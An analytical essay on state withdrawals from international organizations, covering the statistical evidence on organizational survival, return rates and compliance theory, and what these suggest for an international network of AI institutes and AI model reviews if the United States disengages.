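Even without penalties like those in Article XV, states rarely leave international organizations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. No central register exists, so they searched news reports and checked archives. Their *Exiting an international organization*, published by Good Authority, adds that the withdrawals affected only 90 of 534 organizations.

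### Why states leave

Governments usually threaten to leave an international organization to win changes they can't get from inside, and by some calculations about 90 per cent of such threats are not carried out. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. He won lower costs for the United States, particularly compared with China, and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. A count of withdrawals doesn't include this kind of influence. If the AI network dropped "safety" from its name to keep the United States in, the count wouldn't include that either.

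States are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from other members' and when they are losing power. A declining state has reason to bargain now, because its threat to leave will be less effective later, while a rising state can wait. Nationalism and populism are not consistently linked to leaving.

Researchers disagree about whether stricter organizations lose more members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no link between an organization's authority and withdrawal, but their 2024 paper, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, cites a study by two other researchers that found more withdrawals from organizations with more authority. Even a clear finding of no link would be only mild encouragement for a strict AI treaty, since states that dislike strict organizations may never join them.

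In AI, only one of the two causes of withdrawal applies to the United States. Its preferences have moved away from those of most other governments, as its vote against the UN's AI panel showed. But it still has a large lead in computing power, so it isn't bargaining from a weakening position.

### The list of 66 bodies

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 31 United Nations bodies and 35 others, and describes them all as contrary to American interests.

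The total makes the break look larger than it is. Good Authority counts only six of the 66 as formal intergovernmental organizations, and the United States belongs to about 90 such organizations. Most of the rest are forums, coalitions, funds or parts of the UN. Two of them, the UN University and a board of UN agency heads, have no member states, so the United States has no membership in either to give up. For the UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law", which is closer to non-attendance than to formal withdrawal.

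Six is still a lot for a country that had left 18 formal organizations in its whole history, and never more than two in a year. According to the order, Trump's review of other memberships "remains ongoing". The list includes the International Law Commission, whose work on non-binding agreements could matter for the AI network.

The order keeps the United States in the organizations where it has the most power, such as the World Bank, where it has the largest vote, and the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council. This is some reason to expect the country to stay in an AI body whose guidance it helps to write.

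### How many come back

In 2024 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas reported that the departing state later rejoined in 40 per cent of cases. Their 2026 brief puts the share at about half, and in one place at over half. Neither publication explains the difference.

The difference between the 40 and 50 per cent return rates is probably due partly to time. The 2024 study's main data end in 2014 and the newer data end in 2022, so earlier leavers had eight more years to return. But time is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Forty per cent of the 334 withdrawals announced by 2014 is about 134 returns, while half of the 387 in the newer data is about 194. That would mean 60 more returns, although there were only 53 more withdrawals. The two publications probably also count cases differently. The 2024 study already gives a return rate of 49 per cent for economically powerful states.

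The United States comes close to that rate. It left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six. Counted from the announcement of each exit, its absences lasted five years at the International Labour Organization, eight at Interpol, 12 at the International Coffee Organization, 16 at the International Exhibitions Bureau, 20 at UNESCO and 52 at a marine research council. The median absence was 14 years. That is too long for an AI review, since even five years would cover many generations of models.

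### Measuring the risk of death

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014 to find out whether withdrawals cause organizations to end. They counted an organization as having ended if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat, but not if it merged with another or had a successor. By this definition, 136 ended, about a quarter of the total. On average, 0.7 per cent of organizations ended each year.

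The study uses Cox models, a standard method in medical research on survival. Whenever an organization ends, the models compare it with others still operating at the same age to test whether it was more likely to have lost a member the year before. They also adjust for differences in size, region, purpose and kind of membership, and for the two world wars.

The result is usually easiest to read as a hazard ratio, which is an organization's risk of death after a withdrawal divided by the risk for similar organizations without one. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means twice the risk. The study reports the natural logarithms of these ratios as coefficients. The ranges below come from its standard errors, and a range that includes 1 is consistent with no effect.

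| Who left the year before | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | 0.455 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| A founding member | 1.664 | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 |
| An economically powerful member | −36.989 | Practically 0 | Not meaningful |

The first row is the basis for the study's main conclusion, that withdrawals do not generally kill organizations. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the estimate does not show an increase in risk but is so uncertain that the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to a sixfold increase.

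The study also finds no significant effect when several members leave. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, had found that an organization's risk of dying was about three times as high when a third of its members withdrew. The published version leaves out two small organizations that had died because withdrawals took them below three members, and it looks at withdrawals in the previous year instead of the same year. The earlier result may have depended heavily on cases in which the withdrawals were themselves the organization's death.

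### When a founder leaves

A founder's exit is associated with about five times the usual risk that an organization will cease to exist. This would still mean only about 37 in 1,000 organizations ceasing to exist in the following year, instead of 7.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that an organization loses legitimacy when a founding state leaves. They also acknowledge that the exit can be a symptom of problems the organization already has. The International Tin Council tried to keep tin prices up, but demand fell in the early 1980s. Two founders, the United States and Brazil, didn't sign its new agreement in 1982. The council could not stop the fall in prices and ended in 1990. It would probably have failed even if both had stayed.

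The estimate also seems to rest on very few deaths. The data contain 74 withdrawals by founders. At the average risk, about half a death would be expected within a year of these withdrawals, and at five times that risk, between two and three. A result based on so few cases can easily change, and this one loses statistical significance when the study dates withdrawals from the year they took effect instead of the year states announced them. The study's explanation is that by then organizations may have adapted or found other money.

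### When a powerful member leaves

The study defines an economically powerful member as one whose economy is in the top 20 per cent or among the three largest in the organization. The coefficient of −36.989 is too extreme to take literally, because it would mean that losing such a member cuts an organization's risk of death to less than a ten-quadrillionth of its normal level.

A number this extreme almost certainly means that no organization in the data died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit. Fitting the model means finding the coefficient that makes the observed deaths most likely. If one group had no deaths, lowering the coefficient always improves the fit slightly, so the software stops at an arbitrary value. *A Statistical Note on Analyzing and Interpreting Individual-Level Epidemiological Data* (Yoneoka and Saito, 2015) describes this as a known problem when events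 are rare. The draft supports this reading. Its analysis of regional powers gave a hazard ratio of about zero, and it notes that none of the affected organizations had died in the year of the exit.

The data contain 100 withdrawals by powerful states, and none was followed by the organization's death the next year. If withdrawals had no effect and each organization had the average 0.7 per cent risk of death, the chance of seeing no deaths would be about 50 per cent (0.993^100). If withdrawals doubled the risk, the chance would still be about 24 per cent. The estimate therefore can't establish the study's conclusion that a powerful member's exit can help an organization survive. The result also stops being significant when the study uses the dates on which exits took effect.

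Powerful members left 51 organizations, of which 44 survived and five eventually died. (The study doesn't explain what happened to the other two, which may have merged or had successors.) Their death rate was about 10 per cent, compared with a quarter for all organizations. But the comparison is biased in favor of the 51, because an organization that lives for a century has many more chances to lose a powerful member than one that dies after ten years. Large economies may also tend to join sturdier organizations.

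According to the study, the United States left 12 organizations, and none of them died. But the study also describes the American exit from the Tin Council and lists the council among the organizations that died. The count may omit the council because the data lack its final years. Even with the council included, death after an American exit would be rare.

### Return and reform

After a powerful member withdraws, the outcome depends partly on whether the organization reforms and whether the member returns. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas sort the cases into four groups, with examples such as these.

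| | The member returned | The member stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| The organization reformed | UNESCO, after the United States left in 1983 | UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), after the United States left in 1995 |
| It did not reform | International Organization for Migration, after South Africa left in 1980 | International Bauxite Association, after Australia left in 1991 |

The United States left UNESCO over the agency's spending. When President George W. Bush announced the return, he said that UNESCO had "been reformed", but his government also wanted international support for the Iraq war and the "war on terror". The United States left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, and its next exit takes effect on 31 December 2026. UNESCO has survived each departure so far, but it can no longer rely on its largest potential contributor when it makes plans.

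UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left. It cut staff and reorganized, after which Britain and Germany decided to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged more money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight other states had left by 2017, including France and Denmark. Most withdrawals do not lead to others, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a powerful state's exit makes further exits more likely. They caution that states leaving together may simply share a grievance. UNIDO's later withdrawals began 17 years after the American announcement, so a year or two without further exits after a powerful member leaves is little evidence that the remaining members will stay.

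South Africa returned to the migration organization in 1997 because apartheid had ended. The organization had not had to change anything.

The bauxite association represented countries that mine bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. Australia produced 30 per cent of the world's supply. After it left, other members followed, money ran short, and the association ended in 1997. Australia's exit was not the only cause, because governments were also turning against this kind of market control. But it did remove a large part of the production the association existed to coordinate, and an AI review would lose an even larger part of the activity it covers if the United States left.

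The World Tourism Organization is an exception in the last group. The United States left it in 1995 and never returned, and the organization is still running.

The study also finds that organizations were more likely to survive if the departing member later returned. Part of this result is built into the data, because a state can't rejoin an organization that no longer exists. The finding is therefore weaker evidence for trying to win leavers back than it first appears.

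### The price of leaving

Leaving a treaty can also harm the state that leaves. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* studies 222 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, each the first from its treaty. It examines whether other states then became less willing to join treaties that the departing state already belonged to.

Schmidt compared states that had shared the abandoned treaty with similar states that had not, because the number of new treaties changes over time and a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. If both groups had slowed down equally, the withdrawal would not be to blame, but only the fellow members slowed down. Over seven years they joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the departing state than they otherwise would have. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368.

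The effect was larger when a major power withdrew and when the treaty was the charter of an international organization. Withdrawals from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on unrelated subjects. States outside the abandoned treaty did not react, although they knew about the withdrawal. Schmidt concludes that the damage comes more from broken relations with partners than from a general reputation for unreliability.

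The damage from a withdrawal can be temporary. When France left a NATO agreement on the status of foreign troops in 1966, the allies were furious. They became less willing to join treaties with France, but their willingness had returned to its earlier level by 1972, after President Charles de Gaulle had left office.

*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that withdrawal is also associated with lower investor confidence, higher perceived political risk and a smaller chance of election to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The material losses are limited on average. The United States has a permanent seat on the Council, so the effect on elections doesn't apply to it.

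A 7.9 per cent fall in shared treaties is unlikely to stop a great power that badly wants to leave. Leaving an informal AI body may have even smaller consequences. Schmidt's data cover only formal withdrawals from registered treaties, but he finds that less prominent withdrawals do less damage, and a government that quietly dropped out of the AI network might attract little attention.

### Exit as insurance for weaker states

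Founders often write a right to leave into an organization's rules, which is odd if leaving does harm. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, argues that weaker states ask for this right as protection against stronger ones.

Suppose an organization is worth 4 to a weak state when it joins, but the powerful members can later change the rules in their own favour. Without a veto or a right to leave, the weak state could still break away, but it would lose 3 through legal trouble and damage to its reputation. The powerful members can therefore take up to 7, leaving it at −3, before it would prefer to leave. A weak state that foresees this won't join. If it can leave freely, they can take no more than 4 before it leaves. A veto would protect it better, since it could block the change and keep all 4.

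The theory predicts that exit clauses will be more common where members lack a veto. Among 264 organizations founded since 1944, the pattern fits.

| How the organization decides | Organizations | With an exit clause |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimously | 94 | 41% |
| By majority, one vote each | 122 | 57% |
| By weighted votes | 48 | 77% |

Weighted voting usually gives large states more votes, so weaker members have the most to fear from it. The table doesn't prove that weaker members demanded the clauses. Founders choose the voting rules and the clauses at the same time, and Daßler and colleagues do not claim that the rules cause the clauses.

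The argument poses a problem for AI treaties that would make withdrawal difficult. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, for example, a smaller state could be bound by decisions it had no power to block and have no practical way to leave. An easy exit would reassure that state, but it would also let the United States or China leave easily.

### Formal organizations and the AI network

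The survival data measure only whether an organization still exists, and the bar is low. An organization that meets once in ten years and keeps an office open counts as alive, even if it has stopped doing useful work. The political scientist Julia Gray calls such bodies "zombies". The data also don't measure coverage, so the WHO would count as a survivor whether it carried out 20 health evaluations a year or none.

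They also leave out most of the arrangements that matter for AI. They cover only organizations with a founding treaty, at least three member states and an independent secretariat. The WHO qualifies, but Good Authority excludes the UN Human Rights Council, the Paris Agreement and New START. The AI network has no treaty, and the US-China arrangement has only two parties. It isn't clear which way this biases the comparison, because an informal network has no large budget to lose when a member leaves, but also no permanent staff whose jobs depend on its survival.

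Even if the Network qualified, the United States would be hard to place in the results, because it is both a founder and the most powerful member. The estimate for founders suggests that its exit would endanger the Network, while the estimate for powerful members seems to suggest that it wouldn't, but the two don't simply cancel out. If no organization died in the year after a powerful member's exit, the deaths behind the founder estimate must all have followed exits by founders that were not economically powerful. The study therefore has no example of an organization that died within a year of losing a member like the United States, but it also has too few such exits to show that one wouldn't.

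## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below also compares working survival and coverage, which the survival study did not. The powerful state is the United States in every row except New START. The table leaves out the Financial Action Task Force and the US-China talks on AI because no powerful member has left either.

| Arrangement | What the powerful state supplied | How it walked away, and whether it returned | What the others did | Institutional survival | Working survival | Coverage |
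|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN human rights review | Legitimacy, criticism of its allies | Stopped attending in 2025, not back | Kept attending | Yes | Yes, for everyone else | 192 of 193 states |
| WHO health evaluations | Money, experts | Withdrew in 2026, not back | Paid for and staffed the missions | Yes | Mostly, perhaps more slowly | Nearly every country |
| Kyoto Protocol | 36% of industrialised countries' emissions | Rejected it in 2001, never joined | Won weaker targets; Canada later left | Yes | Weakened | About 15% of global emissions in the second period |
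| Paris climate reporting | Money, a tenth of global emissions | Left in 2020, back in 2021, left again in 2026 | Stayed | Yes | Yes, so far | About 90% of emissions |
| Bribery convention | Prosecutions | Stayed but paused enforcement in 2025, partly resumed | Three countries formed a taskforce | Yes | Reviews continue, enforcement is weaker | All members, on paper |
| Open Skies | Aircraft, access to its territory | Withdrew in 2020, not back | Russia left too, 32 stayed | Yes | Few flights, if any | Neither of the two largest nuclear arsenals |
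| Nuclear-test sensors | Money, stations, software | Never ratified the treaty but still takes part | Kept the network running | Yes | Yes | Worldwide, except for small explosions |
| New START | One of the two arsenals | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 | The United States withheld data | No, expired in 2026 | No | None |
| Network of AI institutes | Draft guidance, a link to developers | Still a member but contributes less | Britain became coordinator | Yes | Yes | Depends on the companies |
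| AI summits | Legitimacy | Refused to sign in 2025, signed in 2026 | Most signed in 2025, Britain did not | Yes | Weaker wording on safety | No review to lose |
| International AI Safety Report | Endorsement, an expert adviser | Declined to back the 2026 edition | The other 29 countries stayed | Yes | Yes | Still covers American models |

Only New START has ended, and it had just two members. Whether the other arrangements kept working depended mostly on whether anyone else could supply what the United States had. Australia could support a health evaluation in Papua New Guinea, and Michael Bloomberg's charity could cover a gap in the climate budget. But no other country could offer American or Russian territory for observation flights. Bribery prosecutions are an intermediate case, because other governments can bring them but many rarely do.

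### Cooperation without a dominant power

According to hegemonic stability theory, international cooperation needs a dominant state, or hegemon, that supplies much of the effort and money and pushes others to take part. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, agreed that such a state often helps to create an arrangement, but argued that the arrangement can outlast the state's dominance because keeping it going is easier than starting it. A few strong states can also take the hegemon's place if they watch one another and respond to cheating.

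A simple example shows why that might work. Two states each gain 3 a year from keeping an agreement. If one cheats, it gains 4 that year, but the other then stops cooperating and each gets only 2 a year after that. The cheater gains an extra 1 once and loses 1 in every later year, so cheating benefits it only if it expects less than one more year of dealings with its partner. This assumes that the partner notices the cheating and can retaliate.

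Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, showed that a hegemon's decline can even leave states better off as a group. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas apply this idea to withdrawals and suggest that cooperation may become easier when an obstructive state leaves. They give the example of Japan, which left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 after failing to get the commission's ban on commercial whaling lifted. The remaining members were more united against whaling, but the ban no longer applied to Japan.

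The health evaluations, the climate reports and the Geneva reviews all fit Keohane's argument, because other states kept them going. Open Skies fits it less well, because its 32 remaining members had lost access to the places they most wanted to photograph. A group can replace a hegemon only if its remaining members still have something useful to exchange.

Keohane and Snidal wrote about a dominant state that grows weaker, whereas the United States has left while still powerful enough to obstruct the others. For example, its threats of tariffs and visa restrictions helped delay the plan to cut shipping emissions, which would have been harder for a weakened hegemon to do.

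Tim Heinkelmann-Wild, a political scientist in Munich, studies this second situation. In *After Exit* (2021), he asks why some institutions decay after a hegemon withdraws and others do not. In the book version, he argues that institutions are more likely to last when other actors are both willing and able to lead. The AI institutes had such a leader in Britain, which also provides most of the secretariat for the scientific report. In *The West Must Act Decisively* (2026), he adds that during Trump's first term other Western governments helped institutions by accommodating American demands where they could and defending the institutions where they had to. The AI network may have done something similar when it dropped "safety" from its name. But Britain has no frontier developers to match the American ones, which limits what it can supply as leader.

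### Why the remaining members comply

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They don't claim to have proved this, and they doubt that anyone could. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is not obvious how to turn that record into a compliance rate. Chayes and Chayes find the assumption plausible because governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, officials feel obliged to follow the rules, and governments don't have time to reconsider every decision.

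On this view, most breaches are not deliberate. The wording may be unclear, the government may lack the means to comply, or the required changes may take time. A state may also use unclear wording to test how much it can get away with. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed certain radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge. The United States did not react, and the next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, was about 700 kilometres inside the border.

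A lack of resources explains the behaviour of many weaker states in these cases. Developing countries that struggled with their climate reports mostly blamed a shortage of trained staff and steady funding. But it doesn't explain why the United States stopped taking part, since the country had written a human rights report in 2020 and could have written another in 2025. More money and clearer rules can therefore help keep small states in a review, but they do little to keep a powerful state that objects to the review itself.

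In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high but suggest a less encouraging reason for it. Governments may be signing agreements that require little they weren't already going to do. They compare this to a school orchestra whose rehearsals are cut. A school board member counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than before, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra has actually switched to easier music.

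Downs and his co-authors define an agreement's "depth" as the change it requires, and argue that deeper agreements need stronger punishments. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each punishes cheating by raising its own tariffs again. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because cheating on a deeper agreement is too profitable.

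Arms control offers some support. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty, SALT II, let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent, so complying was not hard. The Washington Naval Treaty required much more and had the worst compliance record of any arms control agreement, according to Downs and colleagues. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. This record casts doubt on Finke's argument, which cites the same treaty's relative success as a reason to leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI treaty.

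The cases differ in what they require of governments and how those requirements are enforced. Kyoto set binding targets but had no strong penalty, and it lost Canada and then most of its coverage. Paris lets governments choose their own targets and has lost only the United States. The Financial Action Task Force gets governments to change their laws, but it can threaten them with a listing that banks and investors may notice. In Vietnam, the bribery reviews reduced bribery only among firms whose home governments had enforced the law.

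However, depth does not explain why the United States left. It left both the human rights review and the Paris Agreement, though they required very little of it.

### Whether agreements change behaviour or select the willing

If states join only the agreements they already intend to keep, the good record of the members that stay is weak evidence of what the agreement achieves. Political scientists have debated this using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. It cannot formally withdraw the promise, but the IMF does not directly punish or reward countries over it. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

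Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) reexamined data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed if they had signed, and in 76 per cent if they had not. But much of the change came about four years before signing, when the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF usually encouraged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions, so the signatories were a selected group.

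Von Stein then tried to separate the effect of signing from whatever had made countries willing to sign, including motives that nobody can measure directly. She concluded that the legal commitment itself had little effect, which she estimated at no more than about 13 percentage points.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can select willing states and still hold them to their promise when breaking it becomes tempting. They also traced most of the gap between the two estimates to other statistical choices, such as how each study handled time. For a fairer comparison, they matched each signatory with a non-signatory that had a similar economy and the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, with a 95 per cent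 range of 4 to 43.

The estimates vary widely, and matching can't rule out differences in resolve that the data do not capture. Still, both sides' estimates suggest some effect. The most reasonable reading is that Article VIII both attracted states already inclined to comply and made compliance more likely, so a simple comparison of members with non-members exaggerates the effect of membership.

Several powerful states followed von Stein's pattern in reverse, changing their behaviour before they formally left. The United States stopped submitting its emissions data while it was still in the Paris Agreement, and recalled its staff from the WHO before its withdrawal took effect. Russia stopped its own Open Skies flights before it announced that it was leaving. Each agreement had stopped constraining the state by the time the withdrawal became official. In AI, a government's failure to contribute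 may likewise be an earlier warning than a formal notice of withdrawal. The American institute had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

The Vietnam study gives some evidence that review can change behaviour, because the member countries' original decision to join can't explain why their firms bribed less after the reviews became stricter. But most of the cases have no such comparison. When other states keep filing reports after an American exit, some may be doing only what they would have done without any agreement.

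### How far the comparison carries to AI

The network of AI institutes does technical work, which is a good sign for its survival. In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data, technical and scientific organizations had slightly less than half the risk of ending that economic organizations had (hazard ratio 0.47, 95 per cent range 0.25 to 0.90). This is probably because members who only want a common method have little to gain by cheating. Security organizations had an estimated ratio of about 1.8, though the range includes 1, which would mean no difference. If the AI institutes began to decide which models companies could release, they would become more like a security organization and lose some of this advantage.

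Membership of the Network also carries few obligations, since there are no dues and nobody has to follow its guidance, so both staying and leaving are easy. Keohane points out that many institutions keep some benefits for their members. Only members of the International Energy Agency, for instance, can receive oil under its emergency sharing scheme. The Network publishes its guidance, so a government that left could go on using it, but would lose its say in the next version and its place in the joint tests.

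In other respects the comparison with AI is much weaker. An AI review without the United States would lose most of what it exists to examine, so the closest precedents are New START and Open Skies. Members of a small group can monitor one another more easily, as Keohane argued, but a group of two cannot continue if either member leaves.

Private companies also control access to most frontier models. The theories treat a state as a single actor that decides whether to admit reviewers, but Anthropic left the British institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 while the United States was still in the Network. American companies could also continue to give access after their government had left. So formal membership predicts coverage less well in AI than in climate or arms control.

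An AI review cannot wait a year or two for an absent state to return, as the human rights review can. If Britain lost access to American models for a year, it would lose warning time that it could not recover when the United States returned.

One advantage of fast progress is that a missed test soon matters less. Once the institute had tested Mythos 5.2, its missing results on Mythos 5.1 were mostly of historical interest. But fast progress may also weaken the threat of retaliation that Keohane's argument depends on. In the example with two states, the expectation of losses in later years deters cheating. A government that believes the first country to build superintelligence will win outright may not care what its rivals do afterwards.

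Keohane's distinction between creating and maintaining an arrangement also applies here. The AI network and the scientific report already exist, so other governments need only keep them going. Nobody has yet created an agreed danger threshold or a system to verify limits on training. Older institutions have survived an American exit, but that is no evidence that governments could build these new ones without the United States.

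### The problem of famous cases

All of these arrangements were prominent enough to make the news when a powerful state left, which could make survival look more common than it is. Prominent institutions tend to have more money, more members and more governments willing to rescue them. A small technical committee that stopped meeting after its main sponsor lost interest might leave almost no record.

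The cases are also less independent than the table suggests, because eight of the eleven rows concern decisions made under President Trump. If other governments stayed because they expected the next president to rejoin, as Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement, all eight could be misleading for the same reason. Most of the exits are too recent to rule out a late second wave of departures like UNIDO's.

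Wider data answer part of the objection, because they show that the mixed results are not just a product of choosing well-known cases. In *ExitUS Dataset*, Heinkelmann-Wild recorded cases in which the United States ended its support for international institutions, whether or not the cases became famous. He found that this was more common than people often assume, and that it was not confined to recent years, periods of American decline or presidents who preferred to act alone. Some institutions decayed afterwards and others were robust, as in the table.

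The survival study also suggests that withdrawals get more attention than they deserve as a cause of failure. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, only about 13 per cent of withdrawals were followed by the organization's death, even counting deaths many years later. Of the organizations that died, 7 per cent had previously had a member withdraw.

The idea that an agreement's survival depends mostly on whether others can replace what the departing member contributed was drawn from these cases, so it needs to be tested on others. The second round of climate transparency reports will provide a test. If the idea is right, most countries should file, and the gaps should be mainly where American money had paid for the work. No dataset of exits can account for agreements that governments never attempted because they expected a powerful state to refuse. A treaty to verify limits on AI could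 easily be one of them.
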